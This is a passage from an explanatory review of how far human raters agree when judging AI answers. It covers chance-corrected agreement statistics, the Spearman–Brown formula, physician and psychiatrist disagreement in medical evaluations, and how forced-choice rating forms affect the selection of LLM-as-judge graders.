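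A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless, though. If 98 of 100 answers are correct, two raters who are each right 92% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will on average produce a table almost identical to Ana and Ben's. Each will reject nine or ten answers, of which only about two are wrong. So they are accurate overall, yet an "incorrect" verdict from either of them is usually a mistake. This may be acceptable to a team that wants to estimate a system's score and can correct for the raters' harshness, but not to one that wants to find the system's errors.

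Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. If two of Ana and Ben's 83 joint acceptances had been joint rejections, kappa would have doubled to 0.26, while AC1 would have barely moved. The standard 95% confidence interval for their kappa runs from about −0.13 to 0.39, so we can't conclude from 100 answers that they agreed more than chance would predict. James recommends reporting such intervals, along with how common each label was. Kim and colleagues had 568 human-written criticisms, which makes their kappa of 0.12 harder to attribute to luck.

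Verbal labels make the confusion worse. Many papers use a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.00 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch devised these cut-offs for kappa and, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, acknowledged that they were arbitrary. Kim and colleagues apply them to both kappa and AC1, so the same verdicts on human-written criticisms are "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke object to using the labels for AC1, because it is nearly always larger than kappa.

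The safest practice is to publish the four counts, from which a reader can compute any of these measures. If the counts aren't published, raw agreement should at least appear beside a chance-corrected figure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both for AI models acting as safety raters, because nearly every verdict on some of its questions was "no". In such cases, alpha and kappa can be low or unstable even when raters nearly always match.

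### How accurate are raters who agree 80% of the time?

Agreement is easy to observe and accuracy usually isn't, so it would be useful to work out one from the other. Under strong assumptions this is possible. Suppose that two raters on a yes-or-no task are each right with probability *a*, that this holds for true and false answers alike, and that one rater's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

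agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Solving for *a* gives:

*a* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two raters judging answers as correct or incorrect are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 80% agreement means that each is right about 89% of the time (or about 11%, if they are nearly always wrong). If they agree on 90% of the answers, each is right about 95% of the time, again assuming they are usually right. Their accuracy is then higher than their agreement because a mistake by either rater alone causes a disagreement.

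The agreement rate limits how accurate the raters can be, assuming only that each answer has one right verdict. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. At 80% agreement, they disagree on 20% of answers, so their average error rate is at least 10% and their average accuracy is at most 90%. The estimate of 89% is close to that maximum, so if its other assumptions fail, the raters' true accuracy is likely to be lower.

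Agreement is most misleading as a guide to accuracy when raters share mistakes. Suppose that one answer in ten states a falsehood both raters believe, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and that their other mistakes are unrelated. At 80% agreement, each rater is then right about 79% of the time, compared with 89% if all their mistakes were unrelated. About 14% of the labels they agree on are wrong, compared with fewer than 2% if all their mistakes were unrelated. Both cases can produce the same table of verdicts, so researchers cannot distinguish them from that table alone.

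The assumption that raters do equally well on true and false answers is also doubtful, because noticing an error often takes knowledge that accepting a plausible answer doesn't. If Ana and Ben are equally accurate on both kinds of answer, their table implies that about 2% of the answers are wrong and that each rater is right 92% of the time. But the table fits equally well if 20% of the answers are wrong and each rater catches only 30% of those, while wrongly rejecting 4% of the true ones. Each rater is then right 83% of the time and misses most of the errors. Two raters' verdicts aren't enough to tell these cases apart, but researchers can do so by checking a sample of the answers against good sources.

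Beigman Klebanov and Beigman conclude in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* that high overall agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for extracting reliable labels from a set of ratings. The reasons above explain why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary because raters may disagree widely on the hard items and still label the easy ones almost perfectly, so a team can keep only the easy ones. The reliability of the result depends on how many errors remain among the labels the team keeps.

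### How much does averaging help?

Most projects combine several people's ratings, and a combined rating is more reliable than a single one. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the size of the improvement for averages. If *R* is the reliability of one rater, as measured by the intraclass correlation, then the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

*k* × *R* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*)

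If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, the combined ratings of two raters have a reliability of 0.67. This rises to 0.75 with three raters, 0.83 with five and 0.91 with ten, so the first few extra raters help most.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a well-known set of 353 word pairs, which 13 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.590, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.950. They then collected two more rounds of 13 ratings per pair from new raters. Single ratings from the two new rounds agreed at 0.574, and the 13-person averages agreed at 0.940. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how reliability rises as more ratings are averaged.

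Many papers report only the reliability of single ratings, even though they use averaged ratings. Wong and Paritosh argue that this understates the reliability of the data, and they recommend reporting both figures. The figure for single ratings describes the rating process, and the figure for averaged ratings describes the labels people will use.

The formula applies only to averages. Majority voting on yes-or-no questions is the most common way of combining correctness ratings, but Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for it. The formula can still give a rough estimate if the team scores each answer by the share of raters who accepted it. Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.13 can stand in for *R*, and with raters like them, the team would need about 20 people for that share to reach a reliability of 0.75.

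Averaging can't remove mistakes that all the raters share. Narayanan applied the formula to the expert and crowdworker panels whose ratings of news summaries barely correlated. The average of three experts' coherence ratings had a reliability of 0.79, and the average of five crowdworkers' ratings had a reliability of 0.83. Averages that reliable would have correlated at about 0.81 if both panels had been measuring the same quality, but Narayanan found a correlation of 0.04. Adding more raters to either panel would have raised its reliability without closing that gap.

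### Is there one truth, or one for each rater?

In the basic version of Chew and colleagues' measurement model, each item has one true label, and errors come from the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. Every rating of an item combines its true label with the error from its difficulty, so no number of ratings alone can separate the two.

The alternative version drops the single truth:

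rater's own truth = shared truth + personal reading

The paper illustrates this with the statement "You're being ridiculous". One rater always calls it offensive and another never does, and both stand by their ratings when they look again. They have different thresholds for offensiveness. In this version, a mistake is a rating that the rater would reject on reflection, so neither rater is mistaken. Items can still be ambiguous, and raters can still have bad habits and lapses, but some of their disagreement no longer counts as error.

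To decide whether a task is better described by a single truth or by personal truths, Chew and colleagues look at where the disagreement comes from. If some items confuse everyone and the raters otherwise behave alike, a single truth is a reasonable assumption. If the disagreement comes from particular raters, or from pairs who repeatedly side with each other, personal truths become more plausible.

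The test needs unusually detailed data. Chew and colleagues used an existing dataset in which four people had labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and had explained their labels in writing. Two months later, the same four people reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had given them.

The two definitions of error gave opposite results. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, items differed from one another more than raters did, and an ambiguous item had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. Some of that increase comes from the method, because they used the ratings themselves to identify ambiguous items. When they counted only labels that a rater later rejected as their own mistake, nearly all the structured variation was between raters,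 and ambiguity lowered the odds of an error by about a third. Raters tended to stand by their reading of an ambiguous sentence even when others read it differently.

The main test then modelled whether a reviewer would approve a given label. About 90% of labels won approval in a typical case. The paper split the remaining variation into four parts:

| Source of variation in approval | Variance |
|---|---|
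| How strict the reviewer was | 1.16 |
| Which item it was | 0.94 |
| How well that reviewer and that labeller matched | 0.23 |
| Who had given the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe this task better, but the evidence is more mixed. Items account for nearly as much variation as reviewers, and a strict reviewer doesn't necessarily hold a different truth, since the single-truth version also allows for stable tendencies. The best evidence for personal truths is that certain reviewers consistently sided with each other, but this effect is much smaller. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, it could also arise because two reviewers use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. With only four reviewers, any estimate of how much people differ is rough.

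How a team should handle disagreement depends on its cause. If difficult items cause most of it, the paper advises clarifying those items and improving the instructions. If it reflects stable differences between people, the paper advises keeping each person's ratings instead of merging them into one label. Keeping separate ratings makes sense for offensiveness but needs care with facts, because a rater can be consistently wrong. For example, a rater might mark "seven years" as literally true, and do so again two months later, because of a stable but mistaken personal reading of the question.

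## How far do raters agree in practice, and are experts better?

Agreement between raters ranges from almost perfect to barely above chance, and it depends more on the task than on the raters' qualifications. For example, undergraduates with an answer key agree closely on whether an AI has answered a graduate-level science question correctly, while psychiatrists without a key hardly agree on whether a reply to a distressed user is good.

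Raters need the least judgement when they compare an answer with a reference answer. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, had two people label 150 AI answers from each of three question sets. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, had three undergraduates compare 3,600 AI answers from six tests with the reference answers.

Raters have more room to disagree when they score answers on a scale. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored AI diagnoses of written medical cases. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored the overall quality of a small model's replies. Experts scored the accuracy of health information about a rare autoimmune disease in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* and about a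 viral infection in *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*.

In other tasks, ratings depend on the rater's view of what an answer should do. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, had five people judge texts about contested historical events. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed physicians' verdicts on medical answers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had psychiatrists score replies about mental health.

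| Task | Raters | Coefficient | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a multiple-choice answer match the key? | 3 undergraduates | Fleiss' kappa | 0.91 to 0.99 | Hua and colleagues |
| Does a short answer match the key? | 2 annotators | Cohen's kappa | 0.76 to 0.91 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Does a short answer about a story match the key? | 3 undergraduates | Fleiss' kappa | 0.69 | Hua and colleagues |
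| Is the diagnosis of a written case right? | 2 experts | Weighted kappa | 0.93 | *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* |
| Is a text closer to the factual account of an event? | 5 people | AC1 | 0.56 | Ortu and colleagues |
| How good is a reply, from 0 to 100? | 9 annotators | Intraclass correlation | 0.996 for their average, about 0.965 for one | Tiwari |
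| How accurate is information on an autoimmune disease? | 3 experts | Intraclass correlation, one rater | 0.64 | *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* |
| How accurate is information on a viral infection? | 5 experts | Intraclass correlation, one rater | 0.20 | *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* |
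| Does a medical answer meet a criterion? | 186 physicians | Krippendorff's alpha | Just under 0.4 | Borgohain and Mariathas |
| How correct is a reply about mental health? | 3 psychiatrists | Intraclass correlation, one rater | 0.20 | Jafari and colleagues |
| How clear is that reply about the AI's limits? | The same 3 | Intraclass correlation, one rater | 0.09 | Jafari and colleagues |

The alpha for physicians is an estimate from the published rates. The agreement values tend to fall as the task leaves more to judgement, but the trend is uneven, partly because of the coefficients used.

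### Matching an answer to a key

Gupta and colleagues' two annotators agreed on the labels for 96%, 91% and 88% of the answers in the three sets. The kappas are easy to interpret because the small models that wrote the answers were often wrong, so neither label was rare.

Even when people agree closely with each other, an automatic grader may agree with them less often. On the set where the two annotators agreed on 96% of answers, a GPT model agreed with one of them on 84% and with the other on 83%.

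Hua and colleagues' undergraduates each judged 3,600 answers in about six hours, or six seconds an answer. They still reached a kappa of 0.91 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They didn't need expertise in the subject because they had an answer key and only had to check whether the model had picked the same option. Raters who follow a key also repeat any mistake in it, including one made by an expert.

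The raters were told to mark ambiguous answers as wrong. This rule helps raters agree, but some of the agreed labels may still be mistaken, because the rule decides doubtful cases without establishing whether the answer is correct.

Agreement was lower where the answer could take many forms. On NarrativeQA, which asks about the plots of books and films, kappa was 0.69 between raters and only 0.67 between their majority verdict and an automatic grader's. It's often unclear whether two short phrases about a story mean the same thing. On SimpleQA, kappa was 0.78 between the undergraduates but 0.98 between their majority verdict and the grader's, so most of their disagreements were probably slips by one person, which the other two outvoted.

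The same paper also reports kappas from 0.67 to 0.81 that a reader could easily mistake for agreement between raters. These measure how consistently the model's answers stayed right or wrong when Hua's team put each question to it in 12 different prompt templates. Because each question was repeated, the 600 answers from each test cover only 50 questions, so the rater agreement figures are based on less varied material than the number of answers suggests.

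A written reference helps less when the answer is long. Ortu and colleagues pair each of 500 events with a factual account and a revisionist one. In one example, a nuclear waste tank explodes in the Soviet Union, and the revisionist account describes it as a small industrial accident. A text can lean towards the factual account and still leave out the worst of what happened, so raters have to decide how much omission is acceptable. When five people judged 30 of the AI's texts, their agreement was 0.56 as measured by AC1.

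That figure may overstate their agreement. AI judges in the same study put about 78% of texts on one side. If the human verdicts were equally lopsided, an AC1 of 0.56 would correspond to 71% agreement and a kappa of about 0.17. None of the five was a professional historian, so the result doesn't show how much historians would agree.

Ortu's team also reports agreement of 0.72 between the AI judges' majority verdict and the human majority, compared with 0.56 between individual people. This comparison is biased towards the AI judges, because a majority verdict varies less than one person's and would agree better with almost any reasonable set of verdicts.

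### Why accuracy scores vary so much between studies

Three experts scoring the accuracy of AI answers on an autoimmune disease had a single-rater reliability of 0.64, while five experts doing a similar task for a viral infection had a reliability of 0.20. Differences between the two sets of answers may explain the gap, rather than less careful scoring by the second group.

An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, so it falls when the answers are similar in quality. Suppose raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. If the answers range from excellent to nonsense and their true quality has a variance of 2, one rater's reliability is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. If nearly all the answers are good and the variance in true quality is only 0.125, the same rater's reliability is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 0.2. As AI answers improve, reliability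 will tend to fall even if raters are as careful as before.

The physicians in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* seem to have been in this position. They rated the medical correctness of every system favourably, with averages between 1.23 and 1.98. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.11, so individual scores were nearly useless. But when the physicians ranked the systems, they still separated the best from the worst, putting Gemini 2.5 Pro first 63% of the time and Google Search last 57% of the time.

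Tiwari's study is at the other extreme. The replies came from an instruction-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and probably ranged from acceptable to very poor. The reported reliability of 0.996 is for the average of all nine annotators. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.965 for a single annotator, close to the average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of annotators.

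Even 0.965 is unusually high agreement for open-ended quality scores on a 100-point scale, and Tiwari says little about who the annotators were. The scores also mix correctness with clarity and following instructions. Other people judging a current model may well agree less.

In Tiwari's case, averaging changed the reliability figure very little because single ratings were already so consistent. Elsewhere, averaging five experts' ratings raised the reliability of the accuracy scores on the viral infection from 0.20 to 0.55, so a paper could describe the reliability of the same ratings as either poor or moderate.

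Yes-or-no questions about serious mistakes don't necessarily get raters to agree. The same five experts also recorded whether each answer contained a major error, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.49. But the confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.83, which is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to very good agreement. Major errors are rare in good answers, so a small study has few cases for measuring agreement on them.

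Asking raters narrower questions is a more promising remedy. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* compares rankings of doctors and AI systems across repeated consultations with different patient actors. Rankings based on a case-specific checklist were very similar, with a correlation of 0.915 for the total score. Ratings of how clearly the doctor explained things, or how well they dealt with the patient's concerns, had poor reliability. Each actor had a separate consultation, so some of the inconsistency may come from differences between the consultations rather than from the ratings.

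Raters don't always agree least on interpretive tasks. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, people rated AI interpretations of what someone had said, and single-rater reliability was between 0.49 and 0.55. This is well above the 0.20 for medical accuracy, although the interpretive study used a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in how strict raters are.

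### Physicians judging medical answers

HealthBench is a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians decide whether an AI's reply meets a written criterion, such as asking for missing information or referring an emergency. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements across 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians made a judgement.

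Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Comparing the two disagreement rates gives the alpha of just under 0.4 in the table.

An automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked 3,000 HealthBench examples using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, however rare either is. Physicians scored 0.681 against one another, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians. A grader can get this result by making fewer random errors than a person, without knowing more medicine.

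#### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to trace where the variation in verdicts comes from. Their main model is:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's difficulty + remainder

Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. The researchers interpret the remaining 81.8% as disagreement specific to each case, which combines physicians' different reactions to particular replies with momentary inconsistency.

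The reading goes too far, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose physicians judge ten replies against one criterion, which five replies clearly meet and five clearly don't, and every physician gets all ten right. The physicians are equally lenient and there is only one criterion, so all the variation falls into the remainder, even though the physicians agreed on every reply.

The published figures allow a rough correction. With "met" counted as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree on it. That rate is about 0.22, so the variance is about 0.11. The remainder has a variance of 0.148, so roughly three-quarters of it is disagreement and a quarter is real differences between replies that physicians agreed on.

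Most of the remainder is still disagreement, so a weaker version of the paper's broad conclusion still holds. The low figure for leniency also holds up. Removing the votes of the seven HealthBench physicians with the most unusual grading habits lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

#### Vague questions and uncertain medicine

The most useful result comes from a subset of 8,526 cases. In a separate group process, physicians had tagged each user's question as having no uncertainty, uncertainty that more information could remove, or only uncertainty that medicine can't yet resolve.

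| Kind of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by 2.55, but real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians can agree that a reply acknowledged unsettled evidence. They may each imagine a different patient, however, when the user has left out their age or symptoms.

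Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical effect is large. If the vague questions had produced as little disagreement as the clear ones, the rate across the subset would have fallen from about 19% to 13%, a cut of almost a third. The share of variation explained is small because physicians either disagree on a case or they don't, and even a factor that doubles the risk of disagreement will explain little of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome.

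This assumes that vagueness causes the disagreement. But the published comparison doesn't control for which criterion the physicians applied, and their disagreement ranged from 19% on criteria about hedging to 30% on those about seeking context. They may have judged the vague questions against criteria that are harder to agree on.

Vague replies may also make raters less likely to agree. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 matching decisions about Chinese medical answers. Their agreement was substantial but uneven, and the difficult replies were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up.

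A test designer could reduce disagreement by adding the missing details to each question, but the test would then be a weaker measure of how well an AI handles questions from real users, who often leave such details out.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote mental health messages of varying severity and had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 reply to them. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales together and discussing practice ratings. They then scored all 360 replies on eight qualities, using five-point scales with written descriptions, without knowing which model had written each reply.

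Single-rater reliability ranged from 0.087 for clarity about the AI's limits to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.204 for correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the team would need to average correctness scores from about 12 such psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to psychotic and suicidal users and least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their scores differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for replies about ADHD. This gap is modest on a five-point scale, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

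In interviews afterwards, the three experts described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C emphasised cultural context and was the strictest.

For example, Experts A and C applied different standards when scoring how clear replies were about the AI's limits. Expert C gave a high mark only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave the same replies a spread of 3s, 4s and 5s.

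Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a compromise none of them would endorse. As Expert B said of the underlying difficulty, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers doubt that more training would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible position.

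The interviews make this believable for the question about limits, but the statistics support it less strongly than the paper suggests. Krippendorff's alpha for that question was −0.203, which the paper interprets as one rater systematically scoring low when another scored high. The paper also reports that Expert C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where Expert A gave a 4, but Expert C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases. The two had very different thresholds, and a large constant gap between their scores is enough to make alpha negative even if their judgements don't run in opposite directions.

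A difference in thresholds is partly fixable. If the rubric asked whether the reply explicitly says that the user is talking to an AI, all three psychiatrists could probably agree. They would still disagree about whether a good reply has to say so. Splitting the question gives a team a reliable record of what the replies contain and makes the choice of standard explicit.

The paper is also inconsistent about its two scales for potential harm. The methods section says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but the results treat a high score as more harm. Expert C gave the highest scores on both harm scales. If high scores mean more harm, this is consistent with a strict rater who readily saw harm. If they mean less harm, Expert C found the replies less harmful than the other raters did, and one of the paper's arguments that this rater applied a single coherent outlook no longer holds.

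Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession. Because only one of them held each outlook, we can't tell whether a rater's scores reflect a clinical philosophy or a personal habit. The interviews took place after the rating, so the experts may have supplied reasons for scores they had given on instinct. Jafari's team presents the result as proof that such disagreement can happen, and asks for replication before anyone generalises from it.

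Both this study and HealthBench mainly assess qualities other than truth. Only one of the psychiatrists' eight scales asks about correctness, and the others concern qualities such as empathy, relevance and encouragement. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench's criteria, at least two of the models labelled 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning that they concern what a reply ought to do. The models often disagreed about this, but each labelled at least 71% as normative. Low agreement on these tasks mostly shows that experts differ over what makes a reply appropriate, and is much weaker evidence about whether they could agree that a drug dose or a date is wrong.

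The agreement score of 0.204 for correctness is harder to dismiss. It may be low because nearly all the replies were correct, which would leave few differences for the psychiatrists to agree on. They may also have let a general impression influence every rating, as suggested by the 0.91 correlation between their scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm, which are different things in principle. Even so, the low kappa among the scientists who judged criticisms of papers also suggests that expertise alone doesn't produce consistent verdicts.

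### Do raters agree with themselves?

No physician in the HealthBench data judged a case twice, and no psychiatrist scored a reply twice, so neither study can separate stable differences between raters from momentary lapses.

When pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas use this result to suggest that momentary inconsistency could make up 20–40% of their remainder. This is little more than a guess, since it applies a figure for one of pathology's hardest categories to short texts about every kind of medical question.

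*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how consistently people rated AI answers, though they judged how similar two answers were, not whether they were correct. Eight raters each saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the two answers swapped. They gave the same score for similarity of meaning, on a five-point scale, in 19 of 24 cases, and no score moved by more than one point.

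Different people agreed with each other much less. Their alpha for similarity of meaning was 0.33, and about 18% of their scores for the same pair were two or more points apart. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences between people, although there were only 24 repeats and some raters may have remembered their earlier scores. *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* re-scores 20 chatbot answers after four weeks and in a new random order, which would make remembering much harder.

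Some parts of a judgement may be more stable over time than others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. AI models' labels were more stable, and Shvets suggests that when labels presented as human are as stable as a model's, a model may have produced them. If correctness ratings behave the same way, raters who recheck an answer will be more likely to pick out the same doubtful sentence than to give it the same grade. A study of one expert labelling myths is weak evidence for this, but a rating team could easily test it.

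Raters can be more consistent when they rank things. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people ranked the sections of 50 research papers twice and gave similar rankings both times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was even more consistent, but according to the paper, this doesn't make it more accurate.

### Experts against crowdworkers

An expert's advantage should lie in noticing errors that other people miss, which agreement figures don't measure. The evidence on this is mostly indirect.

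*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examines DeFacto, a collection of summaries labelled for factual errors. The researchers did the new labelling themselves because they thought it too difficult for crowdworkers. They found errors in 128 (about a quarter) of 500 summaries labelled in DeFacto as consistent with their sources. Two of them separately labelled 150 examples and agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73.

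This shows how many errors a first round of labelling can miss, but it isn't a clean comparison of experts with crowdworkers. The researchers could see the earlier labels and were checking possible errors suggested by an AI model. Anyone taking a second look with that help should find more errors. In some cases the researchers still couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task and found that quality still varied. The paper concluded that the task was hard for people in general. It was hard for the AI models too, since the researchers accepted only about half of the models' annotations as fully correct.

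In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 online recruits matched the study's human coders less often than AI models did. The recruits weren't simply choosing labels at random, because labels from two randomly selected recruits were 10 percentage points more likely to differ on texts that had also divided the coders than on texts where the coders were unanimous. But ambiguity in the texts can't fully explain the recruits' lower agreement with the coders, since it appeared on the more reliable tasks as well as the less reliable ones.

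In Narayanan's reanalysis of news summaries, a more direct comparison, only the experts' ratings distinguished between the systems. That favours experts for ranking systems but doesn't show that they catch more factual errors, because the ratings also covered style.

Lay people's overall impressions sometimes match those of specialists. In the study of connective tissue diseases, patients and physicians both most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last. Patients can judge whether an explanation is clear and reassuring, but this agreement doesn't show that they could have caught a wrong dose.

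Specialists may not agree with each other more than other experts do. Borgohain and Mariathas found no detectable difference in how often HealthBench physicians disagreed when working within their own specialty rather than outside it. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Seniority may help a little. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, senior and junior evaluators both rated AI interpretations of blood tests with good reliability, at 0.60 or above on every quality. The juniors had the lowest figure, for the clarity of GPT-5's answers, while the seniors reached 0.78 for the accuracy of Grok 4's.

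## Do verdicts change with the rating instructions and answer options?

Equally capable raters can reach different verdicts on the same answer because their rating forms differ. Some raters may have to choose a verdict while others can say they are unsure, or some may judge the answer as a whole while others judge each claim separately.

### What a forced choice hides

Suppose a chatbot answers the question "Is a tomato a fruit?" with "No, it's a vegetable." A botanist would call that wrong, a cook might call it right, and a rater may find both verdicts reasonable. Most rating forms use forced choice, where the rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask the rater for a response set, which includes every option they consider reasonable. In this example, the response set could include both "correct" and "incorrect".

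Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model how a forced choice comes about. Each rater has a stable response set, the options they would endorse whenever they did the task carefully. A lapse of attention may add an option or drop one. The rater then picks a single option from what is left. If we ignore lapses, a yes-or-no task gives:

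share who pick "correct" = share who find only "correct" reasonable + *f* × share who find both reasonable

Here *f* is the proportion of unsure raters who choose "correct". It depends on their habits and instructions, so two panels with the same views can give different results. In this invented example, each panel has 100 raters.

| | Lenient panel | Strict panel |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "correct" reasonable | 40 | 40 |
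| Find only "incorrect" reasonable | 30 | 30 |
| Find both reasonable | 30 | 30 |
| Doubtful raters who pick "correct" | 27 | 3 |
| Total who pick "correct" | 67 | 43 |

The majority of the lenient panel rates the tomato answer correct, while the majority of the strict panel rates it incorrect. A panel with no doubts, in which 67 people find only "correct" reasonable and 33 find only "incorrect" reasonable, would give the same total as the lenient panel, so forced choices alone can't distinguish those two panels.

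Some instructions fix *f* in advance. The scientists who judged criticisms of research papers were told to choose "Not Correct" if they had even slight doubt, and the undergraduates who checked AI answers against a key had to mark ambiguous ones as wrong. Both rules push *f* towards zero. This makes panels easier to compare, but readers can't tell from the ratings which rejections were doubtful. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined "maybe" option, which raters must choose whenever they find both verdicts reasonable.

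Rating forms need to define "maybe" especially carefully for factual answers. A rater may tick both options because the question has two reasonable interpretations, or because they don't know a fact, such as when the New York subway opened. Reading more would resolve only the second kind of doubt. If a form records both kinds as "maybe", a question can look ambiguous when the raters just don't know the answer.

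### Picking the wrong automatic grader

Forced choice is especially harmful when a team uses human ratings to select an automatic grader. A grader can have exactly the same response sets as people and still seem to disagree with them, because it picks a different option when more than one is reasonable. A grader with worse judgement can look better if it tends to pick the same option as people in those cases.

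Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial AI models as graders on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked the models for both forced choices and response sets. They picked the grader that scored best on each common measure of agreement with people, then checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs had a given property. Graders picked by the standard forced-choice methods performed as much as 31% worse than graders picked using response sets.

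The models varied widely in how they handled doubt. On a task that involved judging whether summaries were fluent, the estimated chance that a model that had picked "not fluent" also found "fluent" reasonable ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. The two panels above differ by about as much, with 3 of the lenient panel's 33 rejections doubtful (9%), compared with 27 of the strict panel's 57 (47%). On the same task, choosing a model by one standard measure would have meant picking GPT-3.5 Turbo, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best choice for estimating the share of fluent summaries. That choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate.

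The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on assumptions about people's response sets, because the existing datasets recorded only their forced choices. The researchers varied these assumptions across the range they had measured in the models. If people are rarely in doubt, the loss is smaller. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole spread of people's ratings with the grader's, did nearly as well as response sets until people were in doubt about 20–30% of their rejections.

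The 31% figure covers all the tasks in the later version of the paper, including factual consistency, so it is not specific to correctness. The first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gave 34%, but that figure came from an experiment with five models that concerned only toxicity.

A team that already has forced-choice ratings doesn't need to start again. Guerdan and colleagues simulated collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for just 100 items, then using them to estimate how raters choose an answer when they are unsure. This worked almost as well as knowing everyone's response sets. Their model assumes that all raters resolve doubt about an item in the same way, which seems unlikely given how differently the three psychiatrists scored replies about mental health.

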